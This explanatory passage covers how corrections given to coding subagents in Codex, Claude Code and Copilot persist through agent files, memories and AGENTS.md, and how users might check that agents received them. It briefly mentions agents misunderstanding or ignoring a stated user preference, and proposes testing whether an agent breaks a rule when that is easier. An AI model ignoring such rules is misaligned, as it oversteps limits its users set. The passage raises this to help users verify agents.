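OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, also runs subagents. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, OpenAI made them generally available on 16 March 2026. OpenAI's undated *Subagents* explains that users can switch between agents' threads to inspect them, and can ask Codex to steer a subagent while it works. If the user corrects the testing agent by asking Codex, the main agent learns of the correction first and passes it on, but the coding agent still learns of it only if the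 main agent tells it.

The user can make the correction last in three places:

- **The testing agent's own file.** A custom agent has a file of instructions, so a rule written there applies to later testing agents but not to coding agents.
- **Memories.** OpenAI's *Memories*, also undated, describes notes that carry preferences and known pitfalls into later threads. They are off by default, and OpenAI advises against relying on them for rules that must always apply.
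- **AGENTS.md.** This is a file of project instructions, like CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI recommends it for required rules.

OpenAI's page on subagents does not specify whether they read AGENTS.md or the memories. It describes them as sessions that inherit many settings from the parent session, which suggests that they read AGENTS.md like any other session. A user who needs the coding agent to obey the rule would have to check.

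A project can have several AGENTS.md files in different folders. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins them, starting from the top folder, and that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones. Codex stops adding files when they reach a size limit, 32 KiB by default, so if the general instructions are long enough, it will leave out the most specific files. A rule about the public interface could therefore never reach an agent, even if it is in the right folder.

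A correction written in a shared file can also affect other companies' agents. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (August 2025) announced that the agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. A rule the user wrote for Claude's testing agent could therefore change what Copilot does in the same project.

It is less certain whether Claude Code reads AGENTS.md without an import. According to Anthropic's memory page, it reads the file only if CLAUDE.md imports it. The subagents page, which mentions later versions, lists AGENTS.md among the files that subagents may load. Importing AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md should work in either case.

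### Whether the correction did its job

All of this describes how developers designed their tools to behave. It doesn't show whether a correction changes the right agents, and research on how people give feedback to agents only partly addresses that question.

The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies feedback by type, specificity, and whether it comes before, during or after the task. A single judgement of a whole result is easy to give but doesn't identify specific errors. Feedback on a particular sentence or block of code is more useful for learning but takes the user more effort.

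As with failure records, details about a mistake do not show which agents should avoid it. The survey includes systems in which one person works with several agents, but none of its three ways of classifying feedback covers which agents should change.

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) identify twelve problems, three of which concern what users need to tell agents. They argue that users need a way to check that an agent has understood their feedback, because it may misunderstand or ignore a stated preference. Without such a check, users will struggle to improve the agent's future performance. In one example, which resembles the public interface case, an agent fixes a bug without realising that the program must still work with older software.

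With several agents, the user would have to check each one. Claude Code can list the instruction files in a session and record when and why each one loads. That information would show whether the coding agent received the rule, but not whether it understood that renaming a function counts as changing the interface. To test this, the user could ask the agent which changes it now considers off limits, or give it a small task that is easier to complete by breaking the rule.

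Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages on these features give no figures for how often corrections reach the right agents or users have to repeat them. Claude Code may already keep the records needed to measure this, since it stores a separate transcript for each subagent, for 30 days by default. With users' permission, researchers could count how often someone gives a second agent a correction already given to the first, which would suggest that the correction's original scope was too narrow. They could also count how often users add an exception to a stored rule, which would suggest that its scope was too wide. Neither count would include mistakes that users didn't notice.
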